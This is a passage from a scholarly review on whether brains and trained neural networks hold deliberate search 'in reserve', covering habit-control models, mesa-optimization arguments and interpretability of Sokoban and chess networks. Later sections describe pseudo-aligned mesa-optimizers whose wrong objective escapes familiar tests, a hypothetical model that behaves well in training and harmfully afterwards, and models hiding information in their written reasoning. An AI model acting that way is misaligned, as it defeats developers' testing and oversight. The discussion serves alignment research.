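The pre-SMA cells in monkeys come closest to a reserve. They were relatively quiet while the colour repeated and became active when the cue changed, and stimulating the region improved the monkeys' choices. These findings meet three conditions for a reserve: it is little used in routine behaviour, a signal at the time recruits it, and the outcome improves. They do not show that the cells play the same role in other kinds of task, because the monkeys were tested only with colours and eye movements. Hikosaka and Isoda also did not remove the region to test whether this would impair switches more than repeats.

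Evidence is mixed on the condition that disrupting a control region should do more harm in unfamiliar cases. Rushworth and colleagues found that disrupting the pre-SMA impaired only switch trials, but Obeso and colleagues found no effect on switching. Disrupting the left prefrontal cortex did more harm with new letters than with practised ones, but the new letters were also harder. Shima and Tanji's monkeys switched less well when part of the cingulate was silenced, whereas people with cingulate damage often perform nearly normally. No experiment here matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks for difficulty before disrupting a region.

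The best evidence for generality comes from monitoring cells, and for a useful intervention from the monkeys' pre-SMA. Nobody has shown that the same cells both monitor generally and intervene usefully. A brain with general monitoring and many separate ways of correcting particular actions would fit these results about as well as a brain with a single general reserve.

The habits were also mostly weak. The monkeys had seen a colour repeat for up to ten trials, the card sorters had followed a rule for a few minutes, and the people given magnetic brain stimulation had practised a set of letters for 25 minutes. Only reading, in the Stroop task, had been practised for years. Damage to the left lateral frontal cortex makes reading harder to override, but people in that task know from the start that they must ignore the word. None of these experiments disturbed the brain of a skilled driver, typist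 or pianist when a long-practised skill unexpectedly stopped working.

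## Small neural networks trained to act by habit or by deliberation

In a simulation, researchers can decide what a network practises, delete part of it, and run the same test again. This can show which arrangements are enough to produce a division between habit and control, though not how the brain works. Training produces at least some of that division in the models below, whereas the designers specified it in advance in the arbitration model of Daw, Niv and Dayan and in most of the other models described so far.

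### A control network and a simpler default

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) starts from a principle in statistics called minimum description length. It favours the explanation that is shortest once you add a list of whatever it gets wrong. For example, "I drove to work by the main road every weekday except 3 June" is much shorter than a list of a year's journeys.

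They apply the principle to behaviour. An agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a default policy π₀, which is a simplified version of it. Training maximizes

expected reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) is the length of the default's description, and L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the agent's behaviour departs from the default. The constant λ sets the weight given to brevity relative to reward. Moskovitz and colleagues call this minimum description length control.

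The control policy and the default policy each come from a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The two networks have the same size and structure, and both receive the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. The control network always chooses the agent's actions. It learns from reward, with a penalty for departing from the default policy. The default network learns only to imitate the control network.

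The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Suppose the control network gives turning left a probability of 0.9 and turning right 0.1. The divergence is zero if the default gives the same probabilities and about 2.5 bits if the default reverses them. A high value means the control network is overriding the default.

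Random noise keeps the default network simple. During training, the strength of each of its connections varies at random, and the objective penalises low variation. A connection with an average strength of 2 and 50% noise, for instance, will often be as weak as 1 or as strong as 3, so it can't carry precise information. The benefit of a precise connection outweighs the penalty mainly for behaviour that occurs often, so the default network learns common behaviour and the control network handles exceptions.

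The designers built in the two networks, the noise in only one of them, and the rule that the control network determines the final output. They did not specify what information each network would use. In earlier systems of this type, designers had created a difference by hand, hiding some of the input from the default.

In one test, the agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. A cue showed where the goal was, which was the top left corner in 90% of episodes and the bottom right corner in the other 10%. After 30,000 episodes, the agent could reach the less common goal from any starting point. Moskovitz and colleagues then removed the control network, so that the default chose the actions. The agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal. They compare this with a patient with prefrontal damage who often ended up at familiar places instead of the intended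 one, and who did better with frequent reminders of the goal.

The removal test avoids a problem in many studies of brain damage and stimulation, where the unfamiliar task was also harder. The goals were in opposite corners of the same grid, so they were probably about equally hard to reach. But the second goal was rare, not new, since the agent had practised going there about 3,000 times and the control network had learned a policy for it. Nothing in the design makes the network generate possible routes and compare them.

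The Stroop task gave a similar result. The agent had to read the word on 80% of trials and name the colour on the rest. The default network came to use only the word, ignoring the colour and the task cue. The divergence was highest when the agent had to name the colour and the word named a different one. The agent was also slowest on those trials, measured by how many times it had to see the stimulus before its choice was certain enough.

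Habit also influenced the control network. In another simulation, the agent learned to press a lever for a reward. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept pressing after the rewards stopped, because the control network was penalized for departing from the default. Removing the default weakened this effect.

Two further tests came closer to unfamiliar situations. In the first, the agent practised naming colours with no word present and reading words with no colour present. It then saw colours and words together for the first time. Without more training, it named the colour correctly on the vast majority of trials where the two conflicted, and did better than an agent trained only for reward. The agent had generalized to a new combination, though it already knew each colour, word and cue.

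In the second, the agent trained for 40,000 episodes with goals on half the squares of the grid, arranged like the dark squares of a chessboard. The goals then moved to the other squares. The agent found a shortest route to a new goal sooner than a version without the pressure for simplicity, but it still needed further training to do so. A commuter who meets a closed road, by contrast, has to find another route that morning, without many practice trips.

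### An agent that can stop to imagine

In 2024 Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar published a model of an agent that can spend time imagining a route before it moves. They first studied people in an online four-by-four maze, where players who left on one side came back in on the opposite side. Every 20 seconds the walls changed and a reward was hidden on a new square. Once players found it, the game moved them to a random square, and they had to get back to the reward as many times as they could before time ran out. The analysis covered 94 people, who earned a small bonus for each return.

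The researchers estimated how long people thought before each move by subtracting, from the response time, the time each person needed just to see the maze and press a key. They measured that in separate mazes where the screen showed the best route. People thought longer when they were further from the goal and before their first move after a jump.

The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. It receives its position, the positions of the walls, its last action and reward, and the time elapsed. At each step it either moves in one of four directions or performs a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. It draws the imagined moves from its own policy and uses a learned model of the maze to predict where each one leads. The network then receives the imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, as extra input. This input changes the network's activity, and so its next choice,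 but not its connections.

Thinking uses up some of the 20 seconds. Each rollout takes 120 milliseconds, and each real move takes 400. Three rollouts therefore take slightly less time than one move, so they are worthwhile if they save at least one move on average.

The designers gave the agent the ability to perform rollouts and set their maximum length, the time each one took and the format of their results. During 8 million training episodes, the agent learned a model of the maze, when to perform a rollout and how to use the result. After training, about 30% of its steps were rollouts.

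Rollouts improved the agent's choices. The researchers made it perform a fixed number of them before returning to a goal it had found, and then prevented any more. The more rollouts it had performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers withheld the results of the rollouts, so the benefit came mainly from those results rather than from extra processing. In normal play, the agent earned less if it could not perform rollouts. It also earned less if it performed the usual number at random times, which suggests it had learned when imagining a route was useful.

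The agent used a simple kind of internal search, in which imagining a route that reached the goal made it more likely to take that route's first step, and imagining one that failed made it less likely.

Like people, the agent deliberated more when it was far from the goal and at the start of a return trip. When the researchers put it through the same moves each person had made, its probability of performing a rollout correlated only weakly with that person's thinking time (r = 0.19). Distance from the goal predicted thinking time better (r = 0.27), and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.07. Most of the match may therefore arise because longer routes take more planning, which many other models would also predict. The agent also needed millions of episodes to learn a task that people understood from written instructions.

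The researchers found a possible biological counterpart in recordings from rats. While a rat stands still in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze. The rats were more likely to take the first step of such a path if the path reached the goal. The rats may have used the sequences to plan, but a rat that already intended to go the right way might also be more likely to produce a sequence that reaches the goal.

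The agent performed fewer rollouts as training went on, which fits the idea that practice reduces the need for deliberation. However, the experiment did not compare a familiar maze with an unfamiliar one. Only about 3% of the possible mazes occurred in training, so nearly every test maze was new to the agent. A more direct way to test whether the agent holds deliberation in reserve would be to train it in one maze until it almost stopped using rollouts, and then block a corridor without signalling the change to it.

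### One system or two

In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, O’Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) argue that habits and control come from the same brain circuits. In their model, one component proposes a plan, another predicts the result, and a third accepts or rejects the plan. If the plan is rejected, the first component proposes another. A fourth provides the signal the others learn from.

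In a simulated task with ten possible situations and four possible goals, the model's proposals were almost random at first, and it often had to consider several before accepting one. With practice, the first proposal was more often a good one, so the model acted sooner. On this view, a habit is just the fastest path through the system. The commuter's brain proposes the usual turn and accepts it at once, but when the road is closed, it rejects that turn and has to consider others.

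Practice made the model faster, but on test cases outside its training, it did worse than a version without the component that learns to propose good plans. The same learning that produces a fast habit may therefore make new situations harder to handle.

The theory also includes an outer loop, similar to the expected value of control, that sets the amount of deliberation according to the stakes and the time available. O'Reilly and colleagues had not yet added this loop to their simulation. The simulated model predicted the result of every plan, even a well-practised one, so it does not show how a brain that had stopped making such predictions would start again.

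Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue the opposite, that habits and goals belong to separate but interacting systems. They say a familiar setting brings the practised response to mind directly, whatever the person's goal at the time. If they are right, damage to the goal system should leave habits intact, as it did when Moskovitz and colleagues removed their control network. But a shared system could produce the same result if the damage affected only the component that predicts outcomes. A better test would be to damage the component that generates plans, because that should impair habits too if the system is shared.

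### When habits guide planning

Habits may also influence planning. In *How Habit Learning Guides Planning*, Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues (2025) propose that habit learning could determine both when people plan and which possible futures they consider, by giving some futures priority and setting how far to explore them. They derived this idea from a statistical model and tested one of its predictions with people finding their way through a maze. The participants used what they had learned by habit while planning, largely as the model predicted.

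An earlier study, *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, found that people planned only part of the way ahead and relied on habit to judge the rest. They planned fewer steps under more time pressure.

In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) built a neural network that works on a similar principle. It represents the agent's next action as an "intention", a small set of numbers with an uncertainty attached. The network computes a habitual intention directly from what the agent sees. It finds a deliberate one by repeatedly adjusting the intention until the predicted view matches an image of the goal. It then combines the two, and a single policy network turns the result into movement.

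The agent averages the outputs of habit and deliberation, weighting each by one over the square of its uncertainty. In an invented example, −1 means left and +1 means right. If habit gives −1 with an uncertainty of 1, and deliberation gives +1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, their weights are 1 and 4. The weighted average is (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6, so the agent goes right. If further practice reduces the uncertainty of the habit to 0.25, its weight rises to 16, the average becomes (−16 + 4)/20 = −0.6, and the agent goes left.

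The search stops once the combined intention is certain enough. When habit alone is certain enough, the search ends after one round, so practice makes deliberation brief without eliminating it. But a habit that is certain and wrong, such as the driver's at the no-entry street, can also end the search too early.

Han and colleagues trained simulated agents to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, then removed the reward there and gave the agents an image of the right exit as their new goal. Moderately trained agents mostly switched within two trials, while heavily trained agents switched much less often. The researchers supplied the new goal, so the agents did not have to discover that anything had changed.

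In another experiment, an agent that had learned to use both exits could plan towards goals it had not been trained to reach. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, which narrows an otherwise enormous search. They acknowledge that the agent's habits must be varied enough to include the actions the new goal requires. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) notes that these mazes were simple.

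Jensen's agent has a similar limitation, because it draws its imagined moves from its own policy. Suppose the only way out of a dead end begins with a move that the policy gives a probability of 1%. If that probability stayed the same, 15 rollouts would have only a 14% chance of trying that move first at least once. In practice, failed rollouts make other moves more likely, so the agent might do better. Still, planning guided by habit is least likely to consider the least habitual actions, and an unfamiliar situation may require one of them.

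### A learned switch to a separate planner

A planner that does not depend on habit avoids this problem. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) combined a fast reactive network with a conventional search program and trained a third component to choose between them. They aimed to build better machines, not to explain human behaviour, but their system comes closer to holding deliberation in reserve than any of the cognitive models above.

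The reactive part consists of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The switch receives a measure of the networks' uncertainty, which tends to be high on tasks they have not learned. It also receives the distance to the goal and its own last choice, along with how all three inputs have changed over recent steps. Planning ten steps ahead takes five units of time, and carrying them out takes another ten.

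In a box-pushing puzzle, where one bad move can make the task impossible, the combined system took an average of 24 units of time, including planning. A system that always reacted took 133, and one that used the best fixed amount of planning took 45. When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty signal, the combined system's average rose to 74. Removing it made much less difference in some other tasks, probably because the system could detect trouble from its recent progress.

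When the reactive networks could already do every task, the switch learned not to use the planner at all. In another experiment, the reactive networks learned from the planner's solutions, much as Soar stores the results of its searches as new rules. The system again came to rely entirely on the reactive networks.

The researchers supplied the planner and gave it a perfect model of each environment. They trained the switch on both halves of the tasks, so the "unfamiliar" half was new to the reactive networks but not to the switch. The uncertainty measure can also miss a problem if all four networks confidently choose the same wrong action.

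### How close the models come to a reserve

| Condition | Control and default networks | Agent that imagines routes | Learned switch to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little used on familiar inputs | No, the control network chooses every action | Not tested in a familiar maze | Yes |
| Recruited by a signal computed at the time | No, it is always on | Yes, the network's own activity | Yes, mainly uncertainty and recent progress |
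| Serves many tasks | Separate training for each task | Mazes only | Separate training for each kind of task |
| Improves the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal does more harm in unfamiliar cases | Yes for a rare goal, not tested on a new one | Harmful, but no familiar cases for comparison | Harmful overall, but not reported separately |

The control network fails the first condition even though the agent behaves as if it had a reserve. It computes every action, but the two networks agree on common tasks, so an observer who measured only how often control changed the agent's behaviour would conclude that it was idle. Research on people has the same problem, because a person who acts out of habit may have checked the habit and found nothing wrong with it.

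None of these models faced a situation wholly outside its training. Without further training, the control network was tested only on a rare goal or a new combination of familiar features. Jensen's agent solved mazes it had never seen, but they all had the same size, possible moves and kind of goal. Neither experiment introduced a new kind of obstacle or rule.

Jensen's agent and the learned switch show that a network can learn when to use a search process it was given, but not that training would create that process. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some evidence that training can do so in larger game-playing networks. It describes one that solves more of the hard levels of a box-pushing puzzle when it is made to wait a few steps before moving.

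## Arguments about whether training leaves AI systems with a search process in reserve

Most of the networks described so far could search only because researchers had given them a planner or a way to imagine moves. Hubinger and colleagues asked when ordinary training might produce a search process that nobody designed. They call the training procedure the base optimizer, because it searches for connection strengths that score well on a base objective, such as the reward in a game. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches, and its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to compare plans. Programmers choose only the base objective, so the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to give good results in training.

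A mesa-optimizer might search on every input, and it would then have no search process in reserve. Most published arguments are about whether training produces search, and they leave open when a network would use it.

### Direct and amortised optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, uses chess to illustrate the difference between searching for an answer and having learned one. A program that optimizes directly needs only the rules and a lot of computing power. Before each move, it follows many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best results. An amortised policy learns from millions of games which moves suit which positions, then goes straight from the position to a move. Learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all later games.

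Suppose a new rule in chess forbids castling, a standard way to protect the king. Once the direct program has the new rule, it can search for other ways to protect the king. The amortised policy may keep choosing moves that lead to positions where castling would have been strong, until it has learned from games under the new rule. But someone has to give the direct program the rule, so the ability to search does not by itself let it notice that the rules have changed.

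Many systems combine learned judgement with search. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses the first to guide the second. According to the essay, such programs combined them in a fixed way, whereas people switch between them depending on how new the task is and how much else they have on their minds. Labiosa and Hanna's learned switch is a recent exception.

### The case for search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that diverse tasks favour search because a search process only has to solve the current situation, while training has to prepare a network for all of them. Search can also respond to a new situation immediately, whereas training can correct the network only afterwards.

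They express this in a simple model. P is the total amount of optimization that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network itself contributes x bits of optimization in each situation, and f(x) is the amount of training needed to produce a network that can do so. The total for each situation is then

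(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, but the network can apply all of x to whichever one it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 bits and that producing a network with an x of 10 bits uses 600 of them. With 10 situations, training without search provides 100 bits for each, while the searching network gets 400/10 + 10 = 50. With 100 situations, the totals are 10 bits without search and 14 with it. The two are equal at 60 situations.

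Real situations overlap, so what a network learns in one often helps in another. Situations therefore probably have to vary more than this model implies before search is worthwhile. The model also treats all situations alike, so it gives no reason to search in some and not in others. Keeping search in reserve would make more sense if a few situations were common enough to justify learning a response to each, and the rest were rare.

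Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that search can be a compact replacement for a complicated policy. For example, a list of turns through a long maze takes more space to store than a general method for finding a path, so a network under enough pressure for brevity might learn to solve any maze even though it trained on only one. People plan, so a network that predicts their behaviour may also need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own planning.

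General problem-solving methods may also be reusable across domains, as the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued. One method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use the answer as a guide. For example, a driver looking for a way around a closed road can ignore one-way streets at first and head roughly towards the office. Another method is to split a problem into smaller ones and apply the same search to each. Storing a few such methods might take up less of a network's capacity than storing a separate solution for every task.

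These methods still need knowledge of the particular environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have such knowledge if it can reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. Suppose the agent can handle up to n sub-goals in a row, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it choices between incompatible goals and noting which it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

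√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent performs as well as possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals. If the agent is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to about 0.14.

The agent's policy therefore contains the information needed for planning, but Richens and colleagues point out that this does not show that the agent plans. Their proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole environment and that the environment never changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment. A road block, however, changes the environment, and Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a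 fixed one.

### The case for learned heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. Developers typically use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it is efficient to do the work during training. The network then has well-tuned heuristics, rules of thumb that lead straight to an answer. This argument is probably weaker than in 2019, because developers now use more computation to run models, and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) predicts that this amount will keep rising.

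A second obstacle is that training changes a network in small steps, most of which have to improve its performance. A search process may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so training might never produce one, even if the finished process would work well.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenges the argument from brevity. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces error. The essay describes it as finding the best approximate solution within a fixed computing budget, for example 50 sequential steps of 100 million basic calculations each. Human programmers like short programs, and search is often the shortest way to solve a problem exactly. But a network gains little from a short program if a longer one fits the same budget, and search uses steps and memory that could go to better heuristics.

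The essay allows that training may still favour search in mazes that change at random, where there are few regularities to learn, and it lists Wentworth's arguments among its caveats. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it for evaluating many candidates before choosing one, whereas Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan, even if the method considers very few options. A network could lack search in the essay's sense and still have a general capacity that meets the conditions for a reserve.

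Search may also be spread throughout a network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a mesa-optimizer as a separate agent inside it. Each layer of a standard network has its own connections, so a network that repeated the same search step in ten layers would have to learn that step ten times. It may be more efficient to mix a little search with many heuristics, perhaps in different ways for chess and Go. Then researchers could not delete the search process to see whether performance fell more on unfamiliar inputs, and planning in one domain would be poor evidence of planning in another.

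People may not have a general planner either. Much human planning could consist of behaviours copied from other people. A teenager who saves for university may be doing what parents and friends expect, without comparing possible futures. In the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, its author attributes human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate, and doubts that individuals are especially good at search. If that is right, a language model could learn ways of planning from human text without having a general search process. But imitation does not easily explain how the London taxi drivers worked out another route on the spot when they found a street blocked.

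### From brains to networks

The human evidence is one reason to suspect that trained networks have a search process in reserve, but it may not apply to them. People have general control before they acquire a skill. Someone taking a first driving lesson can already plan, follow instructions and stop a mistaken movement. Training shapes a network's responses directly, so the network may never have had a general process to fall back on. Nobody seems to have published this objection in quite this form, although the idea that a network consists entirely of tuned heuristics is similar.

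One reply is that some AI systems do start with a general process. *Learning through Internalization* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. In each round of training, a slow tree search proposed moves, and the network learned to match them. But the search remained in a separate program that the designers had written. Without that program, the network would have no search to fall back on unless it had also learned to search internally.

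*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) supports a better reply. The researchers studied networks that could learn flexibly from examples in the input or more slowly through changes to their connections. Like people, a single network learned material with rule-like structure better when similar examples came together, and material without such structure better when different examples were mixed. A flexible process and a habit-like one can therefore coexist in the same network, although the researchers had trained this one specifically to learn flexibly. Large language models also learn from an enormous variety of text before developers train them for particular jobs, which is closer to the order in which people learn.

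People also keep exercising deliberate control because new problems come up all the time, whereas a circuit that no training input uses gets no exercise. Training adjusts connections according to their effect on performance, and an inactive circuit has no effect, so nothing directly maintains it. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every connection slightly at each step. If each step took 0.001% off an unused connection, about 37% of its strength would remain after 100,000 steps and almost none after a million.

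*Training Trace Priors* addresses the opposite concern, that unused circuits could survive training. It describes a hypothetical model that behaves well throughout training and harmfully only afterwards, and suggests penalising models for circuits that training never uses. This penalty could also remove useful abilities held in reserve.

The main reply to the objection about disuse is that a reserve process could still get some use during training. If it ran on one input in 10,000, it would run 100,000 times over a billion training inputs. It might also share components with everyday processes, as in O'Reilly and colleagues' model of the brain, and everyday use would keep those components in working order. A circuit that was never used at any stage of training is much less likely, because it could have formed only as a by-product of something else.

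The third difference is that people have a reason to use deliberate control sparingly, because it takes time and interferes with other tasks. A standard network does the same number of calculations in each forward pass, its single run from input to output, so leaving a circuit idle saves no computation. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes the related point that this kind of training fixes the running time instead of rewarding speed. A network could therefore search on every input and leave the result unused whenever its heuristics were good enough. Moskovitz and colleagues' control network was likewise always on, even when it agreed with the default.

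Even when a network's running time is fixed, a search circuit that rarely matters takes up room that the network could use for something else, and its output might interfere with a good heuristic unless the network learns to suppress it. Search also takes extra time when a language model writes out its reasoning, because each additional piece of text requires another forward pass.

### Where a reserve could be

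The number of layers in a network limits how many sequential steps it can take in a single forward pass. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* considers this a serious obstacle to powerful search, but not to every kind of optimization. Language models can learn to solve linear regression problems (fitting a line to data) from examples in their input, and they may do so with an internal step-by-step method.

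A recurrent network has more time to search because it can work over several steps, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to make mesa-optimizers more likely. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes a puzzle solver that was built around search but learned to answer in one shot, which made the search redundant. It finds that repeated steps are worthwhile only where one-shot answers fail. A search process held in reserve would be useful in those cases, but the finding does not show that a network would detect the failure and switch to searching.

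A language model can also search in its written reasoning. Everything it writes becomes input to later forward passes, so it can propose a plan, find a fault in it and try another. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) classes such reasoning, along with tree search, as slow inference and a single forward pass as fast inference. The written reasoning is much easier for researchers to interpret than activity inside the network, but a model could in principle hide information for its later passes in the wording.

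Software outside the network can run the search instead, using the network to suggest or judge options. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys such systems and describes some that rely on the language model's own estimates of which steps look promising. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up statistics from many attempts and works better when early signs are misleading. That could matter on unfamiliar inputs, where the model's estimates may be least reliable. Such software counts as a reserve only if a signal from the current problem triggers it, as in Labiosa and Hanna's system.

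Search can also move from written reasoning into the network itself. *Learning through Internalization* is mainly about training networks to give directly the answers they once reached through written reasoning. They then need less computation to answer, much as practice makes people faster. This raises the same question of whether the model would go back to written reasoning when a learned answer no longer fits.

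### What familiar tests could miss

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If a later maze has a blue door and other red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the intended one on training inputs but not on others.

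Keeping search in reserve could make a wrong objective harder to discover. Suppose the agent used heuristics in familiar mazes and searched only in unfamiliar ones. Training would have corrected its heuristics many times but its search objective hardly at all, and tests in familiar mazes would reveal only the heuristics. If search ran on one input in 100,000, 10,000 randomly chosen tests would have about a 10% chance of triggering it at least once. Even if search did run, the test would expose the wrong objective only if the door and the red object were in different places.

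According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an amortised policy will probably behave on new inputs much as it did before, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit. A system that switched between the two might therefore seem predictable in tests but become much less so afterwards.

A network with no search process could also head for the red object, because it had learned to move towards red things. Going to the wrong place is therefore not evidence that a network has a search process in reserve. A more informative test would put an unfamiliar obstacle in front of the red object. An agent that searches might find a way around it, while one that has only learned to move towards red would probably get stuck.

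## Experiments on trained AI systems facing unfamiliar inputs

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle impossible to solve. Because planning matters so much, researchers have used the game to test whether ordinary training can produce a search process that nobody designed.

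Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels of a game using only rewards, without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The network's three layers ran three times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. The performance of an earlier network with a built-in way to imagine moves had fallen by 34% in the same test.

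### Plans inside the network

Good heuristics might also explain these results, so later researchers looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple programs that read one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, a probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate while the agent waited.

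A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans they had found affect what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activity in the network's last layer to favour the long one. The agent then walked the long way 98.8% of the time, and in other levels pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar strength succeeded 28% of the time for walking and 4% for pushing, which shows that the plans guide the agent's behaviour.

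In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network plans. Some of its units each represent one square and one direction, and high activation means that a box on that square should move in that direction. Learned connections extend a route square by square. A wall produces negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can replace it. When two routes would send a box in different directions, they inhibit each other until the stronger one wins, much as schemas do in Norman and Shallice's contention scheduling.

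Whether this counts as search is less clear. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) concluded with low confidence that the network did not search, because they found no sign that it compared the values of several plans. The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and has learned its own measure of how good each move is. The activations along its routes represent this measure, and routes compete on the strength of those activations, which is a crude form of evaluation. The network does not calculate the length of routes, but it tends to choose the shorter of two because that one connects box and target first. I would still call this a simple search process, because the network generates options and picks one.

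It is not a reserve, however, because the network uses the same connections to build routes on every level, familiar or not.

### Taking more time

The network seems to take extra time when its plan is poor. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. They scored how well the network's plan matched the agent's later moves. The score was 51% when a circle began and 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score also rose faster during circles than at other times.

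Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of its early circles. Other versions of the network, trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, replaced many of their circles with waiting. Both results suggest that most of the circling gave the network time to plan. Waiting also prevented a particular mistake in the levels that the network solved only with extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the others.

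This is close to a signal that triggers more deliberation, and nobody programmed it. But the circles occurred on levels like those in training, so the signal may respond to difficulty rather than novelty. It also lengthens a process that is already running, whereas a capacity held in reserve would have to start one.

### Larger and stranger levels

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that planning can find good actions in situations that have never come up before. The Sokoban network can sometimes do this. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans in levels with extra boxes, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. A new wall is much like the commuter's closed road. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the network succeeded.

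Larger levels give a better idea of its limits. The network's output module could only handle a 10-by-10 grid, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that worked at any size. They did not retrain the rest. On a public collection of puzzles, the modified network solved:

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
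| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Solving any of the larger levels is impressive for a network that had never seen one. The drop in performance is hard to interpret, because larger puzzles also tend to be harder. The new output module also matched the original's move only 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels of the usual size.

A simpler test used zigzag corridors, where the route is long but obvious. The network solved every corridor level up to 15 by 15 squares and none from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it ran. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. It therefore already had a method that could work on much larger levels, but its routes were not stable enough over long distances, and it could not detect or correct this itself.

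### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search program, but the network also plays well alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers future moves in a single forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, ran the network on both versions, and copied its activity for one square from the altered run into the original run.

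Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move landed, the most important other square had less than a third of that effect on the same scale. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

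Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions because they expected the network to use look-ahead there, and they do not claim that it does so everywhere. If the network did not use look-ahead in simple positions, look-ahead would meet the first condition for a reserve, but their experiment did not test this.

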